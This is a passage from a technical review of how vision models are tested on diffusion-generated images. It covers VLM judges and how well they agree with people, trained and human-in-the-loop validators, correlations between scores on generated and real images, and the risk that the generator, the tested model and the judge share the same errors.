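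Ruck and colleagues found no sign that judges favour their own company's images. The Gemini judge accepted 65 per cent of Gemini's rain and snow edits, compared with about 86 per cent for the whole jury. They describe this as self-criticism, but that judge's acceptance rate was below the jury's for every editor, by 16 points for Gemini's images, 23 for OpenAI's and 24 for Flux's.

The paper's figures for GPT-4o conflict. In one table, it accepts 86 per cent of OpenAI's edits on average. In another, GPT-4o and Claude together average 97.5 per cent on the same edits, which is possible only if each accepted at least 95 per cent. The second table is consistent with the paper's other totals. If it is right, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for OpenAI's edits was at most five percentage points higher than Claude's, so any favouritism was small. Leaving out each judge's votes on its own company's images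 didn't change the ranking.

### Why did the judges reject images?

The same three models then sorted their written reasons for each rejection. For imgaug, 97.5 per cent of the classifications were for unrealistic appearance alone. For Qwen and OpenAI, first and third in the jury's ranking, most were for altered content alone (67 and 74 per cent). For Gemini, which came second, 36 per cent were for altered content alone and 58 per cent for unrealistic appearance alone. In one of Qwen's fog scenes, a black car and a white van in the middle of the road had disappeared. The fog looked convincing, so a check for realism alone would have passed the image even though the labels for both vehicles were now wrong.

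Qwen received only 25 rejections in 480 votes, but the judges may have missed other changes of this kind. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to list the vehicles, people and traffic lights in 1,000 real daytime driving photographs. GPT-4o, one of the judges in the weather study, missed 2,123 objects and listed 154 that weren't there. The newer GPT-4.5 missed 1,591 and listed 252 that weren't there. Comparing two pictures side by side is a different task and may be easier, but a judge that overlooks a van in the original photograph is unlikely to notice that the edit removed it.

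### How well do judges agree with people?

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings for images from 14 generators and editors. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each image for prompt-following, looks, coherence and freedom from artefacts. On prompt-following, Gemini's rankings correlated with people's at 0.70, slightly higher than the correlation among people (0.67). On artefacts, Gemini's correlation with people was 0.59, lower than the 0.64 among people.

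The model also under-penalised visible flaws. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored images 0.06 higher than people did for freedom from artefacts, which is about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale that people used. The gap may be different for street scenes, because the set included screenshots and charts, where garbled text is a common flaw. The model agreed less with people on images from GPT-Image-1, the best generator. For ordinary edits, its correlation with people was 0.58 on GPT-Image-1's images and 0.71 on Flux Kontext's. People also agreed less with one another on GPT-Image-1's edits, probably because fewer of those edits had obvious faults.

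How well a VLM's judgements agree with people's depends heavily on the model. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four VLMs with human labels on 2,400 generated images, and kappa (κ) ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. In *VETO* (2026), five people judged whether each of 300 edits had succeeded. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87 per cent of the edits (κ = 0.60) and Qwen on 72 per cent (κ = 0.37), while pairs of people agreed with each other on 82 per cent on average.

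In *VETO*, asking about each criterion separately wasn't consistently better than asking one combined question. Gemini's agreement rose slightly, to 88.7 per cent, but Qwen's fell to 56.5 per cent. Requiring evidence from the image helped more in *GenOlympiad* (2026). On 117 questions that needed such evidence, a VLM matched people's answers 68 per cent of the time when asked directly and 91 per cent when it had to ground its answer in the image. Over a wider set of 365 pass-or-fail questions, the automatic method agreed with people on 95 per cent. In the foggy street example, a tester could ask the VLM to mark where the pedestrian is instead of asking whether the label is still correct.

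Irrelevant information in the prompt can also mislead a judge. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) added cues unrelated to the quality of an edit, and 33 of the 34 significant changes in agreement with people were decreases. One cue, an invented majority vote for the edit that people had rejected, lowered agreement for all five judges.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), VLMs and people decided which of two images showed a cultural value more strongly. Kappa between the VLMs was 0.55, but their kappa with the human majority was only 0.12 to 0.30. People rated the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the VLM majority did so in five. The automatic method did better when it only had to decide whether a value was present (κ = 0.65 with human reviewers). Judging cultural values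 is more subjective than finding a pedestrian, but these results illustrate why the weather jury's kappas don't measure its accuracy.

### Training a validator on human labels

A tester can also train a small classifier on examples that people have labelled, instead of writing a prompt. In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues froze the layers of VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, and trained a new final part to label images as valid or invalid. They compared it with six other validators, including three VLMs (LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1). Two others, DAIV and SelfOracle, reject images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The sixth, DeepSVDD, rejects images whose features lie far from those of the training data.

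The test images were handwritten fives, photographed fives from house numbers, and pizzas from ImageNet, all of which a classifier had misclassified. Two people had labelled each one. This table shows how often four of the validators matched the human labels.

| Images | Trained on human labels | Best non-VLM alternative | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 83.4% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
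| House numbers | 85.9% | 79.2% | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 96.1% | 94.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

The VLMs received a written definition of validity but no examples, because examples had made them worse in early trials. Their accuracy varied greatly between image generators. DLFuzz adds faint noise to handwritten digits, and people accepted all of its images. When Maryam and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on DLFuzz images alone, it accepted only 26 per cent of them. On digits from another generator, it was right 94 per cent of the time.

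None of the five generators in the study is a diffusion model. The nearest is Sinvad, which searches the latent space of a VAE or a GAN. On Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, GPT-4o matched human judgements 48 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 70 per cent. The trained validator reached 77 per cent when its training data contained no Sinvad images, but two other validators had exactly the same score, so all three may have accepted every image. A tester should therefore include images from the generator in use among the training examples. This need not take many labels, because the trained validator's accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points with a tenth of the training data, about 35 images for each task.

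These labels also concern validity alone, so a perfect score here wouldn't establish that an image matches its label.

### Leaving the doubtful images to people

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, divide the work between a program and a person. Their method, HiL-TV, compares each edited image with its original using 13 measures, including differences in pixels, texture and the features of a neural network. It then works like this:

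1. People label some of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. The program trains a simple classifier on the 13 measures for those pairs.
3. The classifier labels every remaining pair for which its confidence is above a chosen threshold.
4. A person labels a random batch of the pairs that are left.
5. The program retrains the classifier with all the labels so far and repeats the last two steps until no pairs remain.

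They tested it with SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in power-line equipment. The company had 847 photographs from South Korea and wanted to know whether its system would work in Canadian weather, so it used InstructPix2Pix to add light, moderate and heavy rain, fog and snow. Two people labelled the results, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.69, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13 per cent on which the two labellers disagreed. Company experts then checked that a cracked insulator was still cracked and that no new defects had appeared. Of the 6,493 pairs that remained, 54.2 per cent were valid.

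HiL-TV reached 96 per cent accuracy when people labelled 19.5 per cent of the pairs, and 99 per cent when they labelled 43 per cent. These figures count the human labels as correct, so all the mistakes are among the pairs that the program labelled. Its error rates on those pairs were about 5 and 1.8 per cent.

Real use would probably take more work, because Ghobari and colleagues had first removed the pairs that people disagreed on most, simulated the person with stored labels, and picked the best of 720 configurations after seeing the results. On a public set of small, digitally altered photographs, 96 per cent accuracy required people to label 49 per cent of the pairs. A VLM could replace the classifier if its stated confidence predicted its mistakes well.

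### How many images must people check?

How accurate a judge must be depends on how rare genuine failures are. In an earlier example, 5 per cent of the generated images had wrong labels, and they made up 71 per cent of the classifier's apparent failures. Suppose a judge rejects 80 per cent of the wrongly labelled images and 5 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. As fractions of all generated images, the remaining failures are then 0.0475 × 0.2 = 0.0095 with wrong labels and 0.019 × 0.95 = 0.018 with correct ones. Wrong labels still account for 34 per cent of the remaining failures. To reduce that share to 5 per cent, the judge must accept no more than 2 per cent of the wrongly labelled images.

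People can test whether a judge is that good. If its false acceptance rate is r, the chance that it correctly rejects n bad images in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

Only bad images count towards n, and people have to look through good ones to find them. Sampling from the images that the tested model got wrong, before the judge filters them, reduces this work because bad images are much more common there. The last two columns use the shares of bad images from the example, which are 5 per cent of all images and 71 per cent of failures.

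| False acceptance rate below | Bad images needed, no mistakes | Images to check, random sample | Images to check, failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 41 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 83 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 | 209 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 419 |

The last two columns are averages, and the numbers rise if the judge makes even one mistake. A bound of 5 per cent would then require 93 bad images instead of 59. Sampling from the tested model's failures also measures the judge on the images that matter, since it might do worse on images that confuse the model than on others.

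People also need a clear rule for which images count as bad. The labellers of the power-line images disagreed on about 13 per cent of them, which is far too many for a bound of 2 per cent to mean much. A result for one generator or condition may not hold for another, as GPT-5.1's scores on the two sets of digits showed. To establish the 2 per cent bound separately for fog, rain, snow and night, people would have to check about 840 failures.

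## Do results on generated images predict results on real ones?

Even if people have confirmed every image and label in a generated test set, a model's score on it may not match how the model does in the real world. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 70 per cent of the pedestrians in 1,000 generated fog scenes. A tester might conclude any of the following, listed roughly in order of how much evidence they need:

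1. Another detector that finds 75 per cent in the same scenes is also better in real fog.
2. The first detector will find about 70 per cent of pedestrians in real fog.
3. If the detector does worse in generated fog than in generated rain, it also does worse in real fog than in real rain.
4. The detector misses pedestrians in real fog for the same reasons, such as their faint outlines.

Most of the evidence concerns how models rank. Researchers run many models on both real and generated images, then calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree.

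### Right order, wrong scores

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Here x_i is model i's score on real images, y_i is its score on generated ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. r is 1 if the points (x_i, y_i) lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

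Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's positions in the two rankings, assuming no ties. Neither coefficient measures whether the scores themselves are right, as these five invented models show.

| Model | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
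| A | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| B | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| C | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| D | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| E | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Spearman's ρ is 1 and Pearson's r is 0.97, but accuracy is on average 28 points lower on the generated images than on the real ones. The generated images would help a developer choose the best model, but a developer who required 70 per cent accuracy would reject all five, although four meet the requirement. Adding 25 points to every score would correct A to D but leave E 15 points too low.

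### Forty models in generated fog and darkness

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They collected 40 public segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. They also trained a ControlNet for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Cityscapes to turn segmentation maps into street scenes. They then gave it the maps of the validation photographs, with captions ending in "fog", "rain", "snow", "night" or "india". Each map also served as the label for the image generated from it.

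The real photographs came from ACDC, which covers bad weather and night, and from the Indian Driving Dataset. Pearson's correlation between the tested models' scores on generated and real images was 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain, 0.85 for snow, 0.77 for fog and 0.71 for Indian roads. With images from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the correlation was 0.89 for fog and 0.93 for Indian roads, and about the same for the other conditions.

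Scores on generated and real images should correlate somewhat, because a good model tends to do well on any street scene. Loiseau and colleagues therefore also correlated the real bad-weather scores with scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. For night scenes, the correlation was more than twice as high with the generated images as with the ordinary photographs. For fog, the correlation with the ordinary photographs was 0.78, so a tester could have ranked the models just as well without generating fog images with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

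A correlation of 0.85 still leaves many models in the wrong order. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that generated images put two randomly chosen models in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

This gives 82 per cent for r = 0.85, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The chance is lower when the two models have similar scores, and developers often have to choose between such models.

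The correlations became stable with about 500 generated images, which take a little over half an hour to produce at four seconds per image on an older graphics card. A larger sample reduces only random variation. If the generator always draws night scenes too bright, for example, adding more images won't correct the error.

The correlations were also weaker for many individual classes. For riders, they ranged from 0.16 on Indian roads to 0.55 at night. For bicycles on Indian roads, the correlation was −0.16, which Loiseau and colleagues link to how rarely bicycles appear in those images. Correlations for pedestrians were higher, at 0.52 to 0.86. A team that mainly wants to avoid hitting cyclists therefore can't rely on the correlation for the average score.

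In a second experiment, the team inpainted objects that Cityscapes has no class for, such as zebras and bathtubs, and measured how well the models flagged them as unfamiliar. The pipeline made 23,040 images, from which people picked 656 realistic ones. On several measures, scores on the selected images correlated at around 0.8 with scores on real photographs of unusual objects. The correlations were somewhat weaker for the full set, so selecting images by hand improved the prediction.

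Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated images to filter out weak prototypes before testing on real data. The correlations support that use, but they don't establish that a model scoring 60 on generated night scenes would score 60 on real ones.

### What simple filters already achieve

Generating test images is worthwhile only if it predicts real results better than simpler methods do. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested 15 fixed filters that add effects such as noise, blur, snow or fog to Cityscapes photographs. Segmentation models trained on Cityscapes were run on the filtered images, with each filter at the middle of five strengths, and on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real adverse conditions. The models' average scores across the filters had a correlation of 0.76 with their ACDC scores, and their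 worst scores across the filters were slightly better predictors.

The results for individual conditions varied far more. This table compares them with those for generated images.

| Real condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Closest fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

The snow filter did as well as the diffusion models, although its images don't look like real snow. The result for night is less surprising, because the filter closest to night makes the picture lighter. A filter that overlays pictures of frost predicted results in real fog (0.68) much better than the fog filter did. Visual resemblance is evidently a poor guide to which images will rank models correctly.

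The columns come from different sets of models, which makes them hard to compare. Loiseau and colleagues also tried a fog filter from the same family on their 40 models and got a correlation of 0.70, twice the figure in the table. The strength of the filter may explain part of the difference, but the choice of models probably does too. Even 0.70 was below the 0.78 they got from unaltered Cityscapes photographs. The main comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues has no such baseline, so some of their 0.76 may reflect that good models do well on all kinds of images. Their conclusion that researchers don't need to collect photographs in bad weather is too strong, given their own results for fog and night.

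### A benchmark of synthetic faces

A more recent comparison, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 face recognition models on 12 collections of generated faces and 7 standard collections of real ones. Each model had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. The study measured agreement between generated and real collections in more than one way. The table gives the average correlation with the real collections over four error measures, for six of the generated collections.

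| Collection | Generator | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | diffusion with a 3D face model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DCFace | diffusion | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| CemiFace | diffusion | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | GAN | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | diffusion | −0.46 | −0.52 |

Researchers designed two of these collections, ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE, for testing, and MorphFace and Vec2Face for training. In ControlFace10k, different people look too much alike, and better models tend to get worse scores. The type of generator doesn't explain the results, since both diffusion models and GANs appear at the top and near the bottom.

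The Fréchet distance between real and generated faces doesn't identify the best collections either. Collections with very high distances predicted real results poorly, but CemiFace ranked models less well than Vec2Face even though it was closer to the real faces.

How closely results on generated faces match those on real ones depends on what the tester measures. For MorphFace and Vec2Face, accuracy differed from accuracy on real faces by about 3 percentage points on average, which could make a model with a 1 per cent error rate look like one with 4 per cent. In a stricter test, the tester sets the threshold so that the model never accepts two different people as the same person, then measures the share of genuine matches it rejects. On that measure, the average difference was 24 points, and for one collection of real faces it was 55 to 56 points. A bank could use these generated faces to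 help choose between models, but not to estimate how many customers its system would wrongly reject.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also measured how well the real collections agree with one another. On the stricter measure, each real collection's Spearman correlation with the others averaged 0.58 to 0.78, and MorphFace's averaged 0.79. Agreement among real collections is a fair standard for generated images, which can't be expected to match two real collections that disagree. The disagreement also means that a developer can get a different ranking just by switching from one set of real photographs to another.

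### Few models, or a few weak ones

With a small number of models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval by transforming r to z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforming back. This is the result for a measured correlation of 0.90:

| Number of models | Plausible range for the true correlation |
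|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

The tests described in earlier sections often used only three to six models, too few to establish a correlation. The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and related models tend to make similar mistakes. Of the 40 segmentation models from 2023, 23 use a ResNet and eight are versions of SegFormer.

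Weak models can also make a correlation look better than it is. Suppose four good models score 80, 81, 82 and 83 per cent on real images and 62, 60, 63 and 61 per cent on generated ones. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are both 0, so the generated images are useless for choosing between these models. Adding a fifth model that scores 50 per cent on real images and 25 per cent on generated ones raises r to 0.99, but ρ only to 0.5.

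Something similar may have happened with the synthetic faces. On one error measure, results on SynMulti-PIE had an average Pearson correlation of 0.85 with results on the real collections, but a Spearman correlation of −0.10. The synthetic set may have separated a few poor models from the rest while ordering the others more or less at random. *GraphUniverse* (2025), which generates test data for models that work on graphs, leaves weak baseline models out of its main comparison because they "artificially inflate correlation". Testers of vision models could do the same, or report the correlation among the best ten models separately.

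Even a strong correlation over many models may not hold for the next one. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* trained 90 network designs only on generated pictures of bears and big cats. Their errors on generated and real test images were closely correlated (r² up to 0.92). The researchers then trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. It got at most 0.5 per cent of the generated images wrong, but up to 99.25 per cent of the real ones. This shows that good results on generated images alone cannot guarantee good results on real ones. Nobody would train a classifier like this by accident, but a model trained in an unusual way might depart from the usual pattern to a lesser degree.

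### Finding the weakest condition

Generated images could rank models perfectly in fog and at night and still be wrong about which condition is harder. Correlations calculated separately for each condition wouldn't reveal that error. The edited street scenes in *Cityscape-Adverse* had this problem. Models did worst in edited snow, but on real photographs they did much worse at night than in snow. A team relying on the edited images would have worked on snow first. The real photographs also show different streets, so darkness may not be the only reason for the low scores at night.

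Results on generated images can't be compared with results on real ones for conditions that nobody has photographed. Loiseau and colleagues generated flooded roads and burning buildings, but could only show examples of the models' predictions. Combinations of ordinary conditions are also hard to photograph. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to add fog, darkness, rain and snow to street photographs, each at nine strengths. They tested three vehicle detectors in 4,201 combinations and required an F1 score of at least 0.65. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of vehicles found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of vehicles missed.

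YOLO11s had the best score in clear weather, at 0.782, against 0.734 for Faster R-CNN and 0.699 for RT-DETR-L. With half-strength fog and full darkness, it was the only one to fail, scoring 0.643 against 0.663 and 0.667 for the other two. These gaps are small, but they show that a ranking from clear weather may not hold in a particular mix of conditions.

Testing every mixture of three conditions takes 729 runs per detector, so Li and colleagues used a statistical model to choose the most informative ones. It needed about 70 runs on average to accurately locate the boundary between passing and failing. With a fixed number of runs, it put 23 of 9,120 predictions on the wrong side. However, this accuracy applies to other images edited by the same rules. If the rules make fog too thin, the boundary will be wrong for real fog, however accurately the method locates it. A tester can compare fog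 alone and darkness alone with real photographs, but has to assume that the edits stay realistic when combined.

### The same output for different reasons

A model may score the same on real and artificial images but use different parts of the scene in each. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare the parts used. The study used 2,126 pairs of images from KITTI, a collection of real driving scenes, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates those scenes in a conventional simulator. The results therefore don't directly apply to diffusion models, but the method could.

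For each image x, the program looks for a small change that moves the tested system's output towards a chosen target. It adjusts a copy x′ to minimise

(s(x′) − target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here s is the output, such as a steering angle. The second term keeps the change small, and the third penalises sharp variation between neighbouring pixels. The places where x′ differs most from x are those that matter most to the output. A segmentation model then labels the road, buildings, sky and other classes. For each class k, the program averages the size of the change over its area to get an importance c_k. The final measure is the average squared difference over K = 19 classes:

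C-DFF = (1/K) · Σ (c_k(real) − c_k(simulated))²

Of the three tested systems, one predicted a steering angle, one the drivable area and one the lane lines. In the simulated images, the steering network relied more on grass and soil, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. The other two systems relied more on walls and less on several classes, including fences. Developers could use such a list to find the parts of a simulated scene that need work.

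The evidence that the reasons differ is still weak, particularly for steering. In a check on 50 simulated images, the altered image typically missed its target output by 0.40, five times the tolerance of 0.08 that Safaei and colleagues had set. The program may therefore not have found the changes that control the steering. The formula also calculates the importance of each class on a grid of only 16 by 16 cells, where a small traffic sign can disappear and get an importance of zero. Comparing pairs of similar real images would help by showing how much the measure varies without any simulation. This would serve much the same purpose as the reconstruction controls described earlier.

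### How often driving studies make the comparison

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 222 report some form of evaluation, but only 132 (56 per cent of the 235) compare simulated results directly with real ones or use matched scenes. Among the 103 studies that only try to reduce the gap, the share is 44 per cent. Fourteen of the 235 studies use diffusion models, including the driving tests by Baresi and colleagues, which the review does not count among the direct comparisons.

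Many comparisons cover only part of the system. The review sorts the main measures into four families: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measures from at least two families. A study might show that a detector finds as many cars in generated images as in photographs without testing whether a vehicle using that detector would brake in time.

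Only eight studies report how often a system passes, fails or hands control back to a person. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend separately counting systems that pass in simulation but fail in reality and systems that fail only in simulation. A correlation coefficient treats these disagreements alike, although the first leaves a dangerous fault undiscovered and the second mainly wastes engineers' time. Even for a single image, a tester would need to know both rates before using a generated test to approve a model. Testing a complete drive raises further questions about whether the result would hold in reality.

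## What if the generator, the tested model and the judge share errors?

In many of the tests described so far, one learned model generates the image, another classifies it and a third checks whether it is good enough to count. All three may have been trained on largely the same photographs from the web, so they may share the same gaps in what they learned.

Suppose that few of those photographs show someone pushing a wheelchair through fog. The detector under test often misses such people. The generator rarely draws them, and the judge tends to reject the few it does draw as badly made. In N generated images, the expected number of failures that the tester will see for a condition c is

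N · g(c) · a(c) · e(c)

Here g(c) is the share of generated images that show the condition, a(c) is the share of those that the judge accepts, and e(c) is the detector's error rate on the accepted ones. Suppose the condition appears in one in 1,000 real street photographs and one in 100,000 generated images, the judge accepts a fifth of the generated images that show it, and the detector fails on 90 per cent of images with the condition, real or generated. Ten thousand real photographs would contain about nine failures. Ten thousand generated images would yield an average of 0.018 failures, so the tester would almost certainly see none and report that the detector works.

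Every generator has gaps. If these were unrelated to the detector's gaps, they would hide only a random share of the detector's failures. The circularity argument is that g(c) and a(c) are low for the same reason that e(c) is high, so the test tends to omit the conditions in which the detector fails.

Stability AI warns in its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* that the generator can't write legible text and often defaults to white and western cultures. Anyone testing how a car reads road signs will notice the illegible text at once. The cultural bias is easier to miss, and the streets that the generator seldom draws may also be rare in the tested model's training data.

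Shared errors can also create false failures. If the generator draws a bowl when asked for a ladle, and the judge accepts it as a ladle, a tested model that answers "bowl" is wrongly marked as failing. If the tested model shares the error too and answers "ladle", the test records a pass and the wrong label stays hidden. People can find false failures by looking at the failing images, but they can't find a missing condition this way because no image shows it.

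### ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both problems, because other models helped to choose the benchmark's images. It paired 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images of these pairs from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" or "a knitted backpack".

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 94 to 96 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 75 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. To make a harder test, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that four surrogates got wrong. A surrogate is a known model that stands in for the models people will test later. Three of the four were OpenAI CLIP models, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50.

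Graduate students then checked the images, and crowd workers checked a sample of the resulting set. An image passed if a worker could recognise the labelled object or see that the item shown could be used as one. The workers agreed with 91 per cent of the labels, so if the rest are wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only about 91 per cent. The second criterion is also generous, since something that can be used as a ladle may be a fair example of a small bowl.

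The final set has 4,835 images. This table gives the accuracy of five models that were not surrogates. The last column is for ImageNet photographs that the researchers selected with surrogates in the same way.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Selected ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | – |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
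| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the selection. The same procedure lowered accuracy even further on real photographs, although some of those may have counted as failures only because ImageNet's labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that generated images can match photographs as a source of errors that models share. But before the selection, a CLIP model similar to the one that scored 22 per cent was right about 95 per cent of the time, so the low score doesn't mean that a CLIP model fails on most objects in unusual places.

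Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A, B and C each get 10 per cent of a pool of images wrong, and a tester keeps only the images that A got wrong. A scores zero on them. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B scores 90 per cent. If C also gets 55 per cent of those images wrong, it scores 45 per cent. The three models are equally accurate on the full pool, so the new ranking reflects only how much each model's errors overlap with A's.

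On ImageNet-D, the surrogates would therefore come last however good they are. Other CLIP models still scored about 22 per cent, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for networks trained on ImageNet, so resemblance to the surrogates didn't fully determine the scores. CLIP models also do much better on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with varied backgrounds, where they score 43 to 55 per cent and the ImageNet networks score 22 to 35. These scores don't show how much of the CLIP models' lead the selection removed.

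Some of the difficulty may also be specific to the generator. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on about 111,000 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6 to 27.9 per cent on ImageNet-D, but only from 21.5 to 26.1 per cent on ObjectNet. With the same number of extra ImageNet photographs instead, it reached 10.4 per cent on ImageNet-D and 24.8 per cent on ObjectNet. If the model had mainly learned to cope with unusual backgrounds and materials from the generated images, it should have gained more on ObjectNet, so it probably also learned what Stable Diffusion's objects look like.

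### Shared parts and shared data

The low scores of two VLMs, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, may be weaker evidence than they seem that the failures carry over to very different systems. Each model had to choose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP ViT-L/14 had scored highest. LLaVA did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it gets its information about an image from that same CLIP model, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes.

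LLaVA therefore had to choose between the correct answer and the mistake its own image encoder was most likely to make. On objects made of unusual materials it scored 36 per cent, well below chance. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses a version of CLIP for 336-pixel images, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). That version was also a surrogate, so neither model is an independent test of whether the failures transfer.

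The first versions of Stable Diffusion would share a part with the tested models, because they encode prompts with the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Version 2.1 instead uses the text encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-H, a separately trained model of the same general design, according to Microsoft's catalogue page.

The overlap is in the training data. Stable Diffusion 2 learned from parts of LAION-5B, a collection of web images with captions. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) kept an English pair only if OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 gave the image and caption a similarity of at least 0.28. Filtering by CLIP similarity removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. Stability AI then trained only on images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) explains that a simple linear model computes this score from CLIP's numerical description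 of an image. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic* identifies that CLIP model as OpenAI's ViT-L/14. ImageNet-D tests ViT-B/32 and uses ViT-L/14 as a surrogate.

Many of the discarded pairs presumably had useless captions, but others were probably good pictures that CLIP failed to match with an accurate caption, and the generator was never trained on those. CLIP's high accuracy before the selection fits the circularity argument but doesn't prove it, since generated images are often typical and easy for unrelated classifiers too. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped there, they would have reported that CLIP classifies a bench in a swimming pool more accurately than it classifies ordinary photographs.

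### What a second judge adds

Adding a second judge seems an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two judges accepts a share p of all bad images, and let r be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both accept the same bad image is

p² + r · p · (1 − p)

If each judge accepts 10 per cent of bad images (p = 0.1) and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same bad image 1 per cent of the time. If the correlation r between their mistakes is 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent, so the second judge catches fewer than half of the bad images that the first lets through. In an earlier example, a judge could accept no more than 2 per cent of wrongly labelled images. Two judges with p = 0.1 could meet that limit together only if r were no higher than about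 0.11.

A tester can measure r, the correlation between two judges' errors, on images that people have already identified as bad. If each judge accepts 20 of 200 such images, and both accept 11 of the same ones, r is 0.5. The judges' agreement rate across all images can't replace r, because it mostly counts images that both got right.

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Some engineers also proposed testing two such programs against each other and treating any answer they agreed on as correct. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether such programs fail independently.

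Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Every program was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

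The students had instructions not to discuss the task, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

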